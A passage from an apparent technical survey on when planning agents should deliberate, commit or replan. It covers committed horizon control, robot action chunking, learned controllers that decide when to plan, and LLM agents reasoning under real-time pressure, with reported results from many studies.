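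An agent that monitored only its plan's assumptions would still miss new opportunities. Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld agent reconsidered its plan when a new hole was worth enough points more than its current target to pass a threshold. With a threshold of 20 and a target worth 50, a new hole worth 60 would not make it reconsider, but one worth 80 would. Cariani points out that this rule depends too much on the details of the game. For example, an agent that needs only ten more points to win might do better with a small hole nearby.

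Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when an option scores much better on some feature that the agent can check with almost no effort, such as price, distance or points. Cariani argues that comparing how desirable the two goals are overall would save the agent little effort, because that comparison is almost the whole of deliberation. The easier checks will sometimes be wrong, but if an easy check always predicted the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate.

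### When changing course is expensive

Replanning can be wasteful even if planning takes no time. A data center that keeps revising its demand forecast may repeatedly switch servers on and off, and each switch has a cost. *Using Predictions in Online Optimization* (Chen, Comden and colleagues) studies how many steps a controller should commit to when its predictions are uncertain and every change in its actions carries a penalty.

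Ordinary model-predictive control plans $w$ steps but commits to only the first. It always uses the latest predictions but can incur high switching costs. At the other extreme, the controller commits to all $w$ steps. *Committed horizon control* allows any commitment length $v$ from 1 to $w$. It runs $v$ copies of the planner that replan at staggered times, and carries out the average of their current actions. Averaging suits decisions such as how many servers to run, but not a robot's choice between two corridors, because the average of left and right may steer it into a wall.

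Chen and colleagues prove that the expected cost per step exceeds that of a controller with perfect knowledge of the future by at most

$$\frac{2\beta D}{v} + \frac{2G}{v}\sum_{k=0}^{v-1}\|f_k\|^{\alpha}$$

Here $\beta$ is the switching cost per unit of change in an action, and $D$ is the largest possible change. $G$ and $\alpha$ describe how strongly costs respond to prediction errors, and $\|f_k\|$ measures the size of those errors as predictions reach further ahead. The first term bounds the extra switching costs and falls as the controller commits to more steps, much as $c/n$ does in the simple model. The second term is the average effect of prediction errors over the committed steps.

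The best commitment length depends on how prediction errors grow. If they are independent, distant predictions are no worse than near ones, and the bound is lowest when the controller commits to the whole window. If each error carries over into later steps, distant predictions are worse, and a shorter commitment can be better. For example, if 90% of an error's effect remains after each further step and costs rise in proportion to errors, the controller should commit to one step when $\beta D$ is less than about 0.21 times the immediate cost of a typical error, and to the whole window when it is more than about 2.1 times that cost. Between these values, an intermediate length may be best. Chen and colleagues report that intermediate lengths can reduce costs by more than half compared with either extreme.

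These lengths minimize an upper bound on the cost, so the best length in a real system may differ. Chen and colleagues call the most committed controller "cautious" because it avoids unnecessary changes, which is the reverse of the Tileworld usage. The number of steps an agent carries out before replanning is therefore a better basis for comparing the two fields than the label.

### Repairing a plan or replacing it

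An agent that reconsiders its plan can keep parts of it. Cariani separates when to reconsider a plan from how to revise it. Suppose someone has arranged a trip to New York to see a musical, and then a favorite artist announces a concert in Washington. Comparing the two events may take only a moment, but choosing the concert would mean cancelling the hotel and selling the theater tickets. The agent should count that work when comparing the events.

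Partial plans make repair easier because they separate ends from means. If the bookshop is closed, a person who wants to read a book that day can try the library without reconsidering whether to read the book. In Bratman and colleagues' design, when a means fails, the agent looks for another way to the same end. It reconsiders that end only if it can't find one or something triggers the override.

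Suppose the sixth of the courier robot's ten wards cancels. The robot can take a second to repair its route by deleting that stop and going straight from the fifth to the seventh, or it can take a minute to plan a fresh route. If the repaired route is 30 seconds longer than the fresh one, the repair saves 29 seconds overall. If the repaired route is two minutes longer, the robot should replan. Several small repairs can also add up to a poor route, even if each was sensible when the robot made it.

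The robot may be able to do both, by repairing the route at once and starting to drive while a slower planner looks for a better one. It should adopt the new route only if the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of switching. Repair also keeps the robot closer to what other people expect. If it has told ten wards when to expect it, a completely new order of visits could disrupt all of them to save two minutes of driving.

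### Robots that carry out actions in chunks

Many recent robots face the same choice several times a second. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and predicts a sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*. The lookahead depth is the length of the chunk, which roboticists call the prediction horizon. The commitment length is the number of movements the robot carries out before predicting again, which they call the execution horizon.

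In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) examined why longer commitments help such robots in some studies and hurt in others. The robots learn by imitating people, who do the same task in different ways. Suppose some demonstrators catch a moving trolley with the left hand and others with the right. A robot that replans at every moment may switch back and forth between hands. A robot that commits to a chunk of actions sticks to one method within that chunk, but it reacts late if the trolley changes direction.

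Liu and colleagues mathematically compare two robots that receive the same short history of observations but commit to chunks of actions of different lengths. At the end of a chunk, the robot with the shorter commitment has seen more recent states of the world. The other robot's current action belongs to a plan based on earlier states, so it preserves more of the demonstrator's strategy. The longer commitment is better in a predictable world, where the robot can infer the recent states it hasn't seen, but the shorter one is better when recent states are important and hard to predict. They conclude that no commitment length is best in all conditions.

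Bidirectional decoding replans at every step but tries to keep the same strategy. The robot samples several possible chunks of actions and favors those close to the one it chose at the previous step. Among these, it prefers chunks that resemble the predictions of a well-trained model and differ from those of a weaker one. In seven simulated and two real tasks, the method improved existing models' performance by more than 32% in relative terms. But the robot must generate many chunks at every step, which may be difficult for a large model.

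If the robot stops while a slow model computes the next chunk, every replan adds a pause during which objects can move. The robot can avoid the pause by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one, but the new chunk may not start where the old one left the arm. *Real-time chunking*, a 2025 method by Black, Galliker and Levine, fits the new chunk to the overlapping part of the old one, much as an image editor fills in a missing area to match its surroundings. It requires no further training.

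Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, compared these approaches on moving objects, using versions of the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$. In one task, a robot arm had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. It succeeded in 20% of trials when it replanned every ten steps and waited for each new chunk, and in 60–75% with methods that computed the next chunk during movement. Smooth transitions also mattered. Real-time chunking, which keeps the movement continuous, did as well as a method that delivered its first actions sooner, and the best method also kept the movement continuous.

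The best lookahead in their simulations was about one second, whether that meant 25 or 30 steps. The best commitment length varied even between two training stages of the same model. An early version did best replanning every five steps, and a later version every 15. The later version barely moved at the start of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, it saw almost the same scene and predicted another slow start, so it never got going.

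Li and colleagues also tested a trigger that shortens a chunk when the model's predicted actions are very uncertain, but it never beat the best fixed commitment length. Uncertainty can be high because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image won't help the model choose, and it can be low just before the object moves away. Measuring it also took extra computation, which delayed the next chunk. A better trigger would estimate whether a new observation is likely to change the action, which is close to the value of computation.

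The timing of replanning can matter even if the commitment length stays the same. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot replan every 50 steps but varied the length of the first chunk, which shifted all the later replans. Across 50 tasks, the average success rate was 93.7% with the best timing for each task and 82.5% with the worst. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the best and worst of 50 timings will differ even if timing has no effect. But outdated predictions plausibly explain the failures they describe. In one, the robot failed when it closed its gripper on a shoe according to an old prediction, but succeeded when the timing was changed so that it replanned just before the grasp.

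They then added a small network that decides how much of each chunk to carry out, leaving the robot model unchanged. The network gives a probability of continuing past each of a series of possible stopping points, the first after 15 steps and the last after 50. If the first three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the robot stops at the third point with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.36$. On a real robot, this raised the success rate from 74% to 92% for grasping a bottle and from 44% to 84% for hanging up a mug. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to correcting small position errors before they accumulate, so the result is better evidence about noise than about volatility.

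Other methods use different signals to choose the stopping point. *PACE* (2026) uses the shape of the predicted movement. In one example, its robot carried out 37 steps while approaching a shoe but only 14 near a point where it slowed to start a new movement. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) uses the model's attention, which indicates how strongly each predicted action depends on different parts of the input. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) checks the predicted actions in order and commits to those before the first one that fails.

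A designer should try several fixed commitment lengths before adding any of these methods. In Li and colleagues' conveyor task, further training by trial and error raised the early model's average success rate from 49% to between 64% and 69%. Without that training, the same model reached 71% when it replanned every five steps. Each real-robot comparison used only 15 to 20 trials per setting, so the difference between 69% and 71% is too small to show which approach works better, but changing the commitment length took much less effort.

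## Training an agent to decide when to plan

The rules for when to stop thinking and when to replan depend on quantities that the designer has to estimate, such as how quickly a planner improves and how long its plans stay valid. These quantities can change from moment to moment within a task. Some researchers therefore teach an agent when planning is worthwhile by having it practice on many problems and penalizing it for both thinking and acting.

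### Why designers don't compute the answer

In principle, the agent could calculate the best mix of thinking and acting by solving Lin and colleagues' larger decision problem, whose states include the planner's internal state. That problem is enormous, because even a planner that stored only its preferred move, out of four, for each of 100 squares would have 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, possible internal states. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes add in *Stop! Planner Time* (2024) that predicting how a planner will progress on a new problem is at least as hard as solving that new problem.

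Training an agent to decide when to plan moves most of the computation for that decision to before the agent starts. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different choices, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually makes the better choices more often. The result is a *controller*, usually a small neural network, that can decide almost instantly whether to plan. Like other reactive policies, the controller may decide poorly in situations unlike those in training.

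Training also helps when the agent can't tell how good its current plan is. Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping table needs that information, but planners that deal with chance often have only a rough estimate. The controller in *Stop! Planner Time* learned to judge progress from signs such as how much the planner had searched. Fully evaluating the plan at every step would have increased the computation needed for planning by 50–100%, and a controller trained with these evaluations learned to stop almost immediately. The *Stop! Planner Time* controller could also switch the planner between faster and more thorough settings during planning. But the agent had to finish planning before it acted and then follow the plan to the end.

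### Choosing where to stop and think

Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) removed that restriction in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*. Their controller can alternate between planning and acting, so it can also choose where to plan.

Suppose a minute of planning would shorten the courier robot's route by four minutes. The robot is in a busy corridor, where stopping would block beds and trolleys, so the designer counts each minute of waiting there as three. An alcove one minute ahead, on the way to every ward, has no such penalty, so a minute of waiting there counts as one. Planning in the corridor gains 4 − 3 = 1 minute, while planning in the alcove gains 4 − 1 = 3. A myopic rule compares planning now only with never planning, so it stops the robot in the corridor. A controller that also considers planning later drives to the alcove first.

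At each step, the controller receives the state of the world $s$, a summary of the planner's progress, and a few facts about the problem, such as how often actions fail. It can then choose to *act*, which carries out the next action in the current plan, or to *plan* for a fixed period. If it plans, it also chooses a setting that makes the planner either faster or more thorough. The cost of a step is

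$$C = \begin{cases} C(s, \pi(s)) & \text{if the agent acts} \\ C(s, \text{nop}) & \text{if it plans} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the action that the current plan recommends and "nop" is the same no-operation action as in Lin and colleagues' model. Because the second cost depends on $s$, thinking can be cheap in one place and expensive in another. The controller learns to minimize the total cost of reaching the goal.

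Budd and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 randomly generated problems in each of two domains and tested it on 1,000 others. In *ObstacleRacetrack*, a car has to reach either of two finish lines. The nearer one may be blocked, and the car finds out only by driving there. It should therefore make a simple plan for the near finish and work out the harder route to the far one only if the near one is blocked. In *RadWorld*, a robot crosses a radioactive area and tries to keep its total exposure low. It absorbs radiation both while planning and while moving, so it should plan where radiation is low.

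They compared the controller with three alternatives: Lin and colleagues' myopic metareasoner, the 2024 controller, and planners that spend a fixed share of their time planning. For each problem, they measured the *excess cost*, which is how much the agent's cost exceeded that of a perfect plan obtained without any thinking. The table gives the average excess cost relative to the new controller's:

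| Method | ObstacleRacetrack | RadWorld |
|---|---|---|
| New controller | 1 | 1 |
| Myopic metareasoner | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| 2024 controller, plans only at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |
| Best fixed share of planning | 1.51 | Not significantly worse than the 2024 controller |

These ratios make the differences look larger than they are in total cost. If a perfect plan has a total cost of 100 and the new controller's is 150, a ratio of 1.37 means a total of about 169, which is 12% more.

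In the racetrack, the controller planned more when the obstacle was present, and did some of that planning after reaching it. In one RadWorld problem, it planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation and planned for longer, and then planned only once more in an 80-step journey. Taking away its control over the planner's speed made performance 18% worse in the racetrack but made almost no difference in RadWorld, so the advantage in RadWorld came mostly from choosing when and where to plan.

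The controller's loss also has a theoretical bound, but it is very loose. If the true value of each choice differs by at most $\epsilon$ between any two situations that look the same to the controller, its loss is at most $2\epsilon C_{\max}H^2$, where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $H$ is a limit on the expected number of steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $C_{\max} = 1$ and $H = 100$, the bound is 200, although the expected cost of the whole journey can't exceed 100.

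The controller cannot send the robot to a good place to plan. If the alcove were down a side corridor, nothing would make the planner route the robot there, and the controller could only wait until the route happened to pass somewhere quiet. A designer could add such places to the planner's options, but the planner and the controller would then have to be more closely coordinated.

Neither domain is volatile. The obstacle is either present or absent from the start, the radiation levels stay the same, and the planner has an accurate model of everything except the obstacle. Delaying detailed planning until the agent has seen more should also help in a volatile environment, since a plan made later has less time to become outdated. But neither domain tests how the controller handles changes that happen while it is planning.

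### Reacting or planning

An agent may also have a reactive policy that is good enough in familiar situations. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to choose between such a policy and a slower planner.

The reactive policy consists of four neural networks that learned to copy the planner's actions on half of the tasks. When the networks disagree or have low confidence, the situation is probably unfamiliar, so the controller receives a score of their uncertainty. It also receives the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of all three. The controller does not observe the environment directly, because it would then be unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the reactive policy.

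The controller can take one reactive step or choose a short, medium or long plan, which covers 15%, 30% or 50% of the task's usual length. Every action takes one unit of time, and making a $k$-step plan takes another $\alpha k$ units. The reward for choosing a plan is therefore $-\alpha k - k$, compared with $-1$ for a reactive step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a ten-step plan takes 15 units to make and carry out, so it is worthwhile only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

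The table shows the average return, where a number closer to zero means the agent reached the goal sooner. The other agents made the same choice every time.

| Task | Trained controller | Always react | Always short plan | Always medium plan | Always long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push (push three boxes to their targets) | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, unlock a door) | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 |
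| Fetch (move a robot arm around obstacles) | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 |

The controller did best in every task, but its lead varied. In Navigation, an agent that always made short plans was only 4% worse. In Box Push, where a box pushed into the wrong corner gets stuck, short plans did far worse than no planning at all, probably because they ended before the consequences of a bad push appeared. The controller learned to avoid short and medium plans altogether in Box Push.

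Since the reactive policy had learned only half of the tasks, any fixed choice would be wasteful on some of them. The comparison is therefore a fairly weak test, and it doesn't show whether training works better than a simple rule such as planning whenever uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The inputs did matter, however. Removing the history lowered the average return across the five tasks from −24.1 to −43.5, and removing the uncertainty score lowered it to −36.8. But the controller did slightly better in Box Push without the distance to the goal.

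When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the controller planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. They conclude that the controller had learned when to plan but not how long its plans should be.

Noise affected how often the agent acted reactively and how far ahead it planned. The researchers replaced a fraction of the agent's actions with random ones in the tasks with discrete moves, and disturbed its movements in the others. The lowest level of noise, at which 10% of discrete moves were random, raised the share of reactive choices from about 45% to 70% and reduced the share of long plans from about 20% to 5%. At higher levels, long plans became even rarer, but short and medium plans became slightly more common again because the reactive policy was still poor at the tasks it hadn't learned.

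Much of this change is explained by the agent always carrying out its plans to the end. If each action has a 10% chance of being random, a 5-step plan has a 59% chance of running without a random action, but a 15-step plan has only a 21% chance. A longer plan increased both how far the agent looked ahead and how long it went without replanning, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An agent that planned 15 steps ahead but replanned after five might have kept planning that far ahead despite the noise.

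This is not direct evidence about volatility, because the environment did not change while the agent planned, the planner's model was accurate, and nothing could interrupt a plan once it had begun.

In a final experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. As the four networks' outputs converged, the controller planned less, until it relied entirely on reactive steps. The reverse, a return to planning, is still untested. If the rules of the environment change but the situations look familiar, the networks may keep producing similar but wrong outputs. The uncertainty score would then stay low, and only a lack of progress toward the goal would reveal the change.

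### How often a language model should plan

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2026; first released in 2025) studies how LLM agents can decide when to plan. Many such agents reason before every action, a method called ReAct. The paper's agent writes a plan in ordinary language, keeps it in context while it acts, and can replace it at any step.

They define the *planning advantage* as the expected improvement from replacing the current plan:

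$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is everything the agent has in view at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is the existing plan, $p_t$ is the new one, and $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from then on. The agent should plan only if this advantage exceeds the total cost

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The first part is the price of generating the plan, and the second is the harm from the delay. The third is the cost of the instability that comes from replanning too often. (The subscript "noise" refers to erratic behavior by the agent, not to random results of its actions.) They model it as

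$$C_{\text{noise}} = k\, f\, (1 - \bar{Q})$$

where $k$ is a constant, $f$ is how often the agent plans and $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of its plans, from 0 to 1. Halving the frequency would therefore halve the cost of instability, and so would making plans half as flawed. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem, since they never calculate this cost in training.

Paglieri and colleagues first tested how the frequency of planning affects the performance of Llama 3.3 70B without further training. The model played 100 games of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and 100 of a game in which the agent searches for a target in a network but sees only the nearby part. They made the model plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. In both games, it did best with an intermediate frequency. In Crafter, it scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned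 every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step.

The search game gave some evidence of instability. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often an agent returned straight to the place it had just left. The agent that planned at every step did this most, but the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. Having a plan seems to have kept the agent on course as long as it didn't replace the plan too often. Instability may not be the only reason constant planning did worse. Planning at every step also produces a lot of text, and language models can miss important details in long inputs.

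The obvious next step was to ask the model to plan only when necessary. This didn't work reliably, because the models tended to plan either every time or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two stages:

1. The 70B model played 1,024 games of Crafter. In each game it planned at a fixed interval of between 2 and 12 steps, using 16 different styles of planning. The 8B model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions.
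2. The 8B model then played Crafter itself and learned by reinforcement learning. It decided at every step whether to write a new plan before choosing its action.

The table shows the scores in Crafter and the average number of tokens the models generated:

| Model | Training | When it planned | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | None | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B | None | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
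| 70B | None | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B | Reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B | Reinforcement only | Own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B | Imitation only | Own choice | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B | Both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B | Both stages | Own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both stages, the 8B model scored 0.387, while an 8B model that went through both stages without plans scored 0.298. The model that planned also scored slightly more than the best 70B result of 0.379 and generated 85% fewer tokens, but it had practiced the game and the 70B model had not, so that comparison is weak evidence about planning. Without the first stage, the model that could choose when to plan did worse than the one that never planned.

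Penalizing an agent for planning can easily go wrong. In early runs, penalties for invalid actions, long responses and frequent planning often led the agent to stop planning entirely, so Paglieri and colleagues removed them. When they later tested a penalty for each token, the agent planned less but scored about the same. They suggest that after enough training the model no longer needed to write out much of its reasoning. In another test, they loosened the constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, and the agent ended up writing only one plan, at the start of the game.

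Another language model judged the trained agent's plans. The agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The remaining 39% fit neither description, though the agent may have completed some of them later. After the first stage alone, the figures were 16% and 35%, so reinforcement learning improved the agent's decisions about when to replan, but many of them may still have been poor.

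Crafter has monsters and other sources of change besides the agent, but the game paused while the model generated text, so latency did not hurt performance. At 50 tokens a second, the 70B model would have needed about 13 minutes to generate its 38,836 tokens, and the trained 8B model would have needed 34 seconds for its 1,714. In a game that kept running, planning at every step would probably have done much worse than it did here.

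### Does the best frequency hold for stronger models?

The instability formula suggests that stronger models should be able to replan more often, because their plans are better. But a stronger model may also need fewer written plans, because it can choose good actions without them. Paglieri and colleagues found signs of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model than the Llama models. It did best in the search game when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the game was too easy for it to need a plan. It also did clearly worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, though partly because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning. A designer therefore can't assume that the best interval for one model will be best for another, and should repeat the sweep after changing models.

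Later tests showed large savings from planning less, but little sign that constant reasoning worsens a trained agent's results. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B model to skip reasoning when its earlier reasoning was still sufficient. They took successful runs and deleted the reasoning from one turn at a time. If the model still assigned about the same probability to the recorded actions at that turn and all later ones, they left the reasoning out. They trained the model on these shortened runs, then on its own successful runs shortened the same way.

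Compared with ordinary training, this reduced reasoning tokens by 32% in simulated science experiments, 80% in online shopping, 46% in using apps and 62% in answering questions by searching. Success rates stayed within 1.4 percentage points of those from ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that several larger models already skipped explicit reasoning at some turns without this training.

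This method may remove thoughts that an agent needs in a volatile environment. Suppose an agent considers, before paying, whether the price has changed. If the price stayed the same in the recorded run, deleting that thought would not change the recorded actions, so the method would treat it as unnecessary. An agent trained this way could learn to skip checks that matter only when something changes. Including runs in which the environment changes would reduce this risk.

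In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), Deng, Hou and colleagues trained an agent that decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act without one. Reinforcement learning lengthened their 30B model's plans by 22.8% on average but raised the share of turns with a plan only from about 84% to 86%. Removing the option to skip planning increased reasoning tokens by 11% and reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 65.2%. The agent still planned too much on some simple tasks.

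Plans lengthened least in web tasks, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the uncertainty of the web. But they had also cut the training plans for difficult web tasks to at most two steps, so the agent may have learned to write shorter plans there. The cut seems sensible, since accuracy fell to 65.3% without it.

The amount of new information since the last plan is probably a better guide to when an agent should plan than the number of steps. Planning every four steps was best in Crafter, where a step may move the agent by one square. The agent that planned at 86% of its turns was doing web tasks, where a turn can bring back a whole page of new information. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern within a single study, where their agent skipped reasoning at 70% of its turns in the science experiments but at only 6% when it answered questions by searching.

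*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Zhang, 2026) compared planning one step at a time with making a complete plan and revising it only when needed. On well-defined questions about data, the two approaches were equally accurate, but complete plans used a third to half as many tokens. The tasks were stable, so an agent that replanned only when needed had few changes to miss.

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that replanned when its partner behaved unexpectedly. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490, and one that asked a separate language model when to replan did so 119 times and earned 1,480. The extra replanning reduced the reward by only about 3% but required many more calls to the model.

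Replanning at the right time helps little if the new plan is no better than the old one. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 could plan routes through a large network of real-world knowledge. They usually chose sensible strategies, but after a setback they often went round in loops instead of finding a new approach. An agent that does this needs better ways to recover, such as a record of what it has tried, as well as a better trigger for replanning.

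Replanning can also get slower as a task goes on. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that each request to the planner may include recent observations, earlier failures and messages from other agents, so the input keeps growing. Its controller decides whether to call the planner and limits how long the input can be and how long the call can take. By the square-root rule for commitment length, an agent whose planning takes twice as long late in a task should commit to about 40% more steps, unless it can shorten the input.

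## Language-model agents in a world that moves while they reason

Crafter paused while the agents in the previous section wrote their plans, so slow planning did no harm. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 60 tasks from six kinds of video game, both with the game paused while the model responded and with the game running. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev took half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six kinds when the games were paused, but when they kept running it scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough to do well, since none of the 13 models tested scored above 16.62.

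### The two loops

In the *synchronous* loop, the environment waits for the agent to act, while in the *real-time* loop it moves on after a fixed interval and applies a default action if the agent has none ready. How much harm a delay does depends on that default action. In a cooking game, the default may be to stand still, which only wastes time. In Snake, the default is to keep moving straight, which may lead into a wall.

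An agent can also fail by acting on an old observation. In one of Pan and colleagues' Snake games, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, and the model took 824 milliseconds to choose a left turn. The turn would have been safe from the square where the model had seen the snake. But the snake moved down before the turn took effect, so it turned left into a deadly decoy.

Pan and colleagues use *action age* for the time between the model's observation of the game and the moment its action takes effect. It can be longer than the response time because the game accepts actions only at certain moments. If the model observed the snake at the start of one move, its response came too late for the next move and took effect at the one after, 1,334 milliseconds after the observation. A model that took 1,300 milliseconds would have acted at the same moment, while one that took 650 would have acted a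 whole move earlier. A small gain in speed therefore helps only if the response arrives in time for an earlier move.

### Separating difficulty from time pressure

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym to vary task difficulty and environment speed separately. It has three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it eats apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it cooks with a scripted partner that chooses at random where to put its onions. The researchers made the games harder by requiring a longer crossing, adding obstacles or lengthening the kitchen counter. They ran each agent 32 times per setting and scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

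The reactive agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without extended reasoning, and chose one action per step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length, and wrote a list of actions to carry out. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 in the easy games to 0.15 in the hard ones. The table shows how the agents did at medium difficulty as the games sped up. The last column is AgileThinker, which combines both approaches.

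| Tokens per step | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The games differed in how much delay they allowed. When the interval fell from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens, the planning agent's score dropped from 0.96 to 0.40 in Snake, barely changed in Freeway, and rose in Overcooked. This is probably because a collision ends the game in Snake, while the agent can recover from one in Freeway, and an idle cook in Overcooked only loses time.

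These games were slow by human standards. DeepSeek's service took about six minutes to generate 8,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time, advancing the games every six minutes, and AgileThinker again did best in all three.

### Planning and reacting in parallel

AgileThinker runs two models at once, one in a planning thread and one in a reactive thread. The planning thread reasons without interruption, even if the game moves on. The reactive thread starts near the end of each step, reads the latest state and whatever the planning thread has written so far, and chooses an action before time runs out. For example, if each step allows 8,000 tokens and the reactive thread needs 2,000, the reactive thread starts after 6,000.

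In one Snake game, the purely reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planning agent had worked out that this apple led to a trap, but at step 3 it was still reasoning about the state at step 1 and had not acted. AgileThinker's reactive thread read this unfinished reasoning and headed for a safer apple.

As the games got harder, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50, a much smaller drop than the reactive agent's. But running a second thread didn't always help. In Snake with 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent alone scored 0.96, while AgileThinker scored 0.83.

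The reactive thread did best with about 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. With only 500, it couldn't make use of the plan. With too many, it started early, so it had less of the planner's reasoning to use, and then sat idle after choosing. Wen and colleagues recommend giving the reactive thread roughly the most tokens it would use without a limit. Running two models takes more computing power, but when the threads had to share limited capacity, the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

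AgileThinker's plan may be stale when the reactive model reads it, so the prompt includes the time of the observation the plan was based on and allows the model to depart from the plan. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) illustrates the risk of relying on stale reasoning. It tested two small Qwen models on tasks where commands had to respect locks that could change. When a later event made an old note wrong, a model that didn't reason again before acting mostly failed to respond to the event. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history with one lock in a different state, the model followed that reasoning even though it contradicted the model's own history. A reactive thread therefore needs enough time to compare the plan with the latest state.

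A simpler fix would be to cut off R1's reasoning in time for it to act. When Wen and colleagues did this at 4,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.01, far below V3's 0.39. R1 produced useful actions mainly when it finished reasoning within the limit, and otherwise it usually produced no action. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, R1 improved to 0.66 in Overcooked but still scored zero in Freeway.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a built-in reasoning limit, had similar trouble. In Freeway it scored 0.93 with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 0.76 with 16,000. With 8,000 it scored 0.09, slightly below its 0.12 with reasoning switched off, and it often exceeded its limit. Neither model had learned to reach a conclusion on time in these games.

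### Training against a clock

Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself when to stop reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on Snake and on Frogger, another road-crossing game, and made three changes to the usual method:

1. The model practiced in games that kept running, so it experienced the consequences of acting late.
2. The program inserted each new state into the model's ongoing reasoning instead of waiting for the model to act.
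3. The games started slowly, with 1,600 tokens per update, and sped up every 40 training steps until they reached the target speed.

Each interval had to be about 20% shorter than the one before to reach 50 tokens per update over 640 training steps. The table shows the share of available reward in Snake as the researchers added the changes one by one. The new task had different rules from those in training.

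| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + practice in real time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradual speeding up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

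Practice in real time helped at every speed. Receiving new states during reasoning helped most at 200 tokens, perhaps because a shorter interval leaves little room to reason about each state before the next arrives. Speeding up gradually made the largest difference on familiar tasks at 100 tokens. Since the researchers added the changes in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much the second or third would help alone.

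They also compared the fully trained agent with others in both games. One of the others, S1, trained under a fixed limit that forced it to act at every update. The next table shows how much reward each agent lost when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50.

| Agent | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 18% | 31% |
| S1 (fixed limit) | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
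| Synchronous training | at least 97% | at least 97% |

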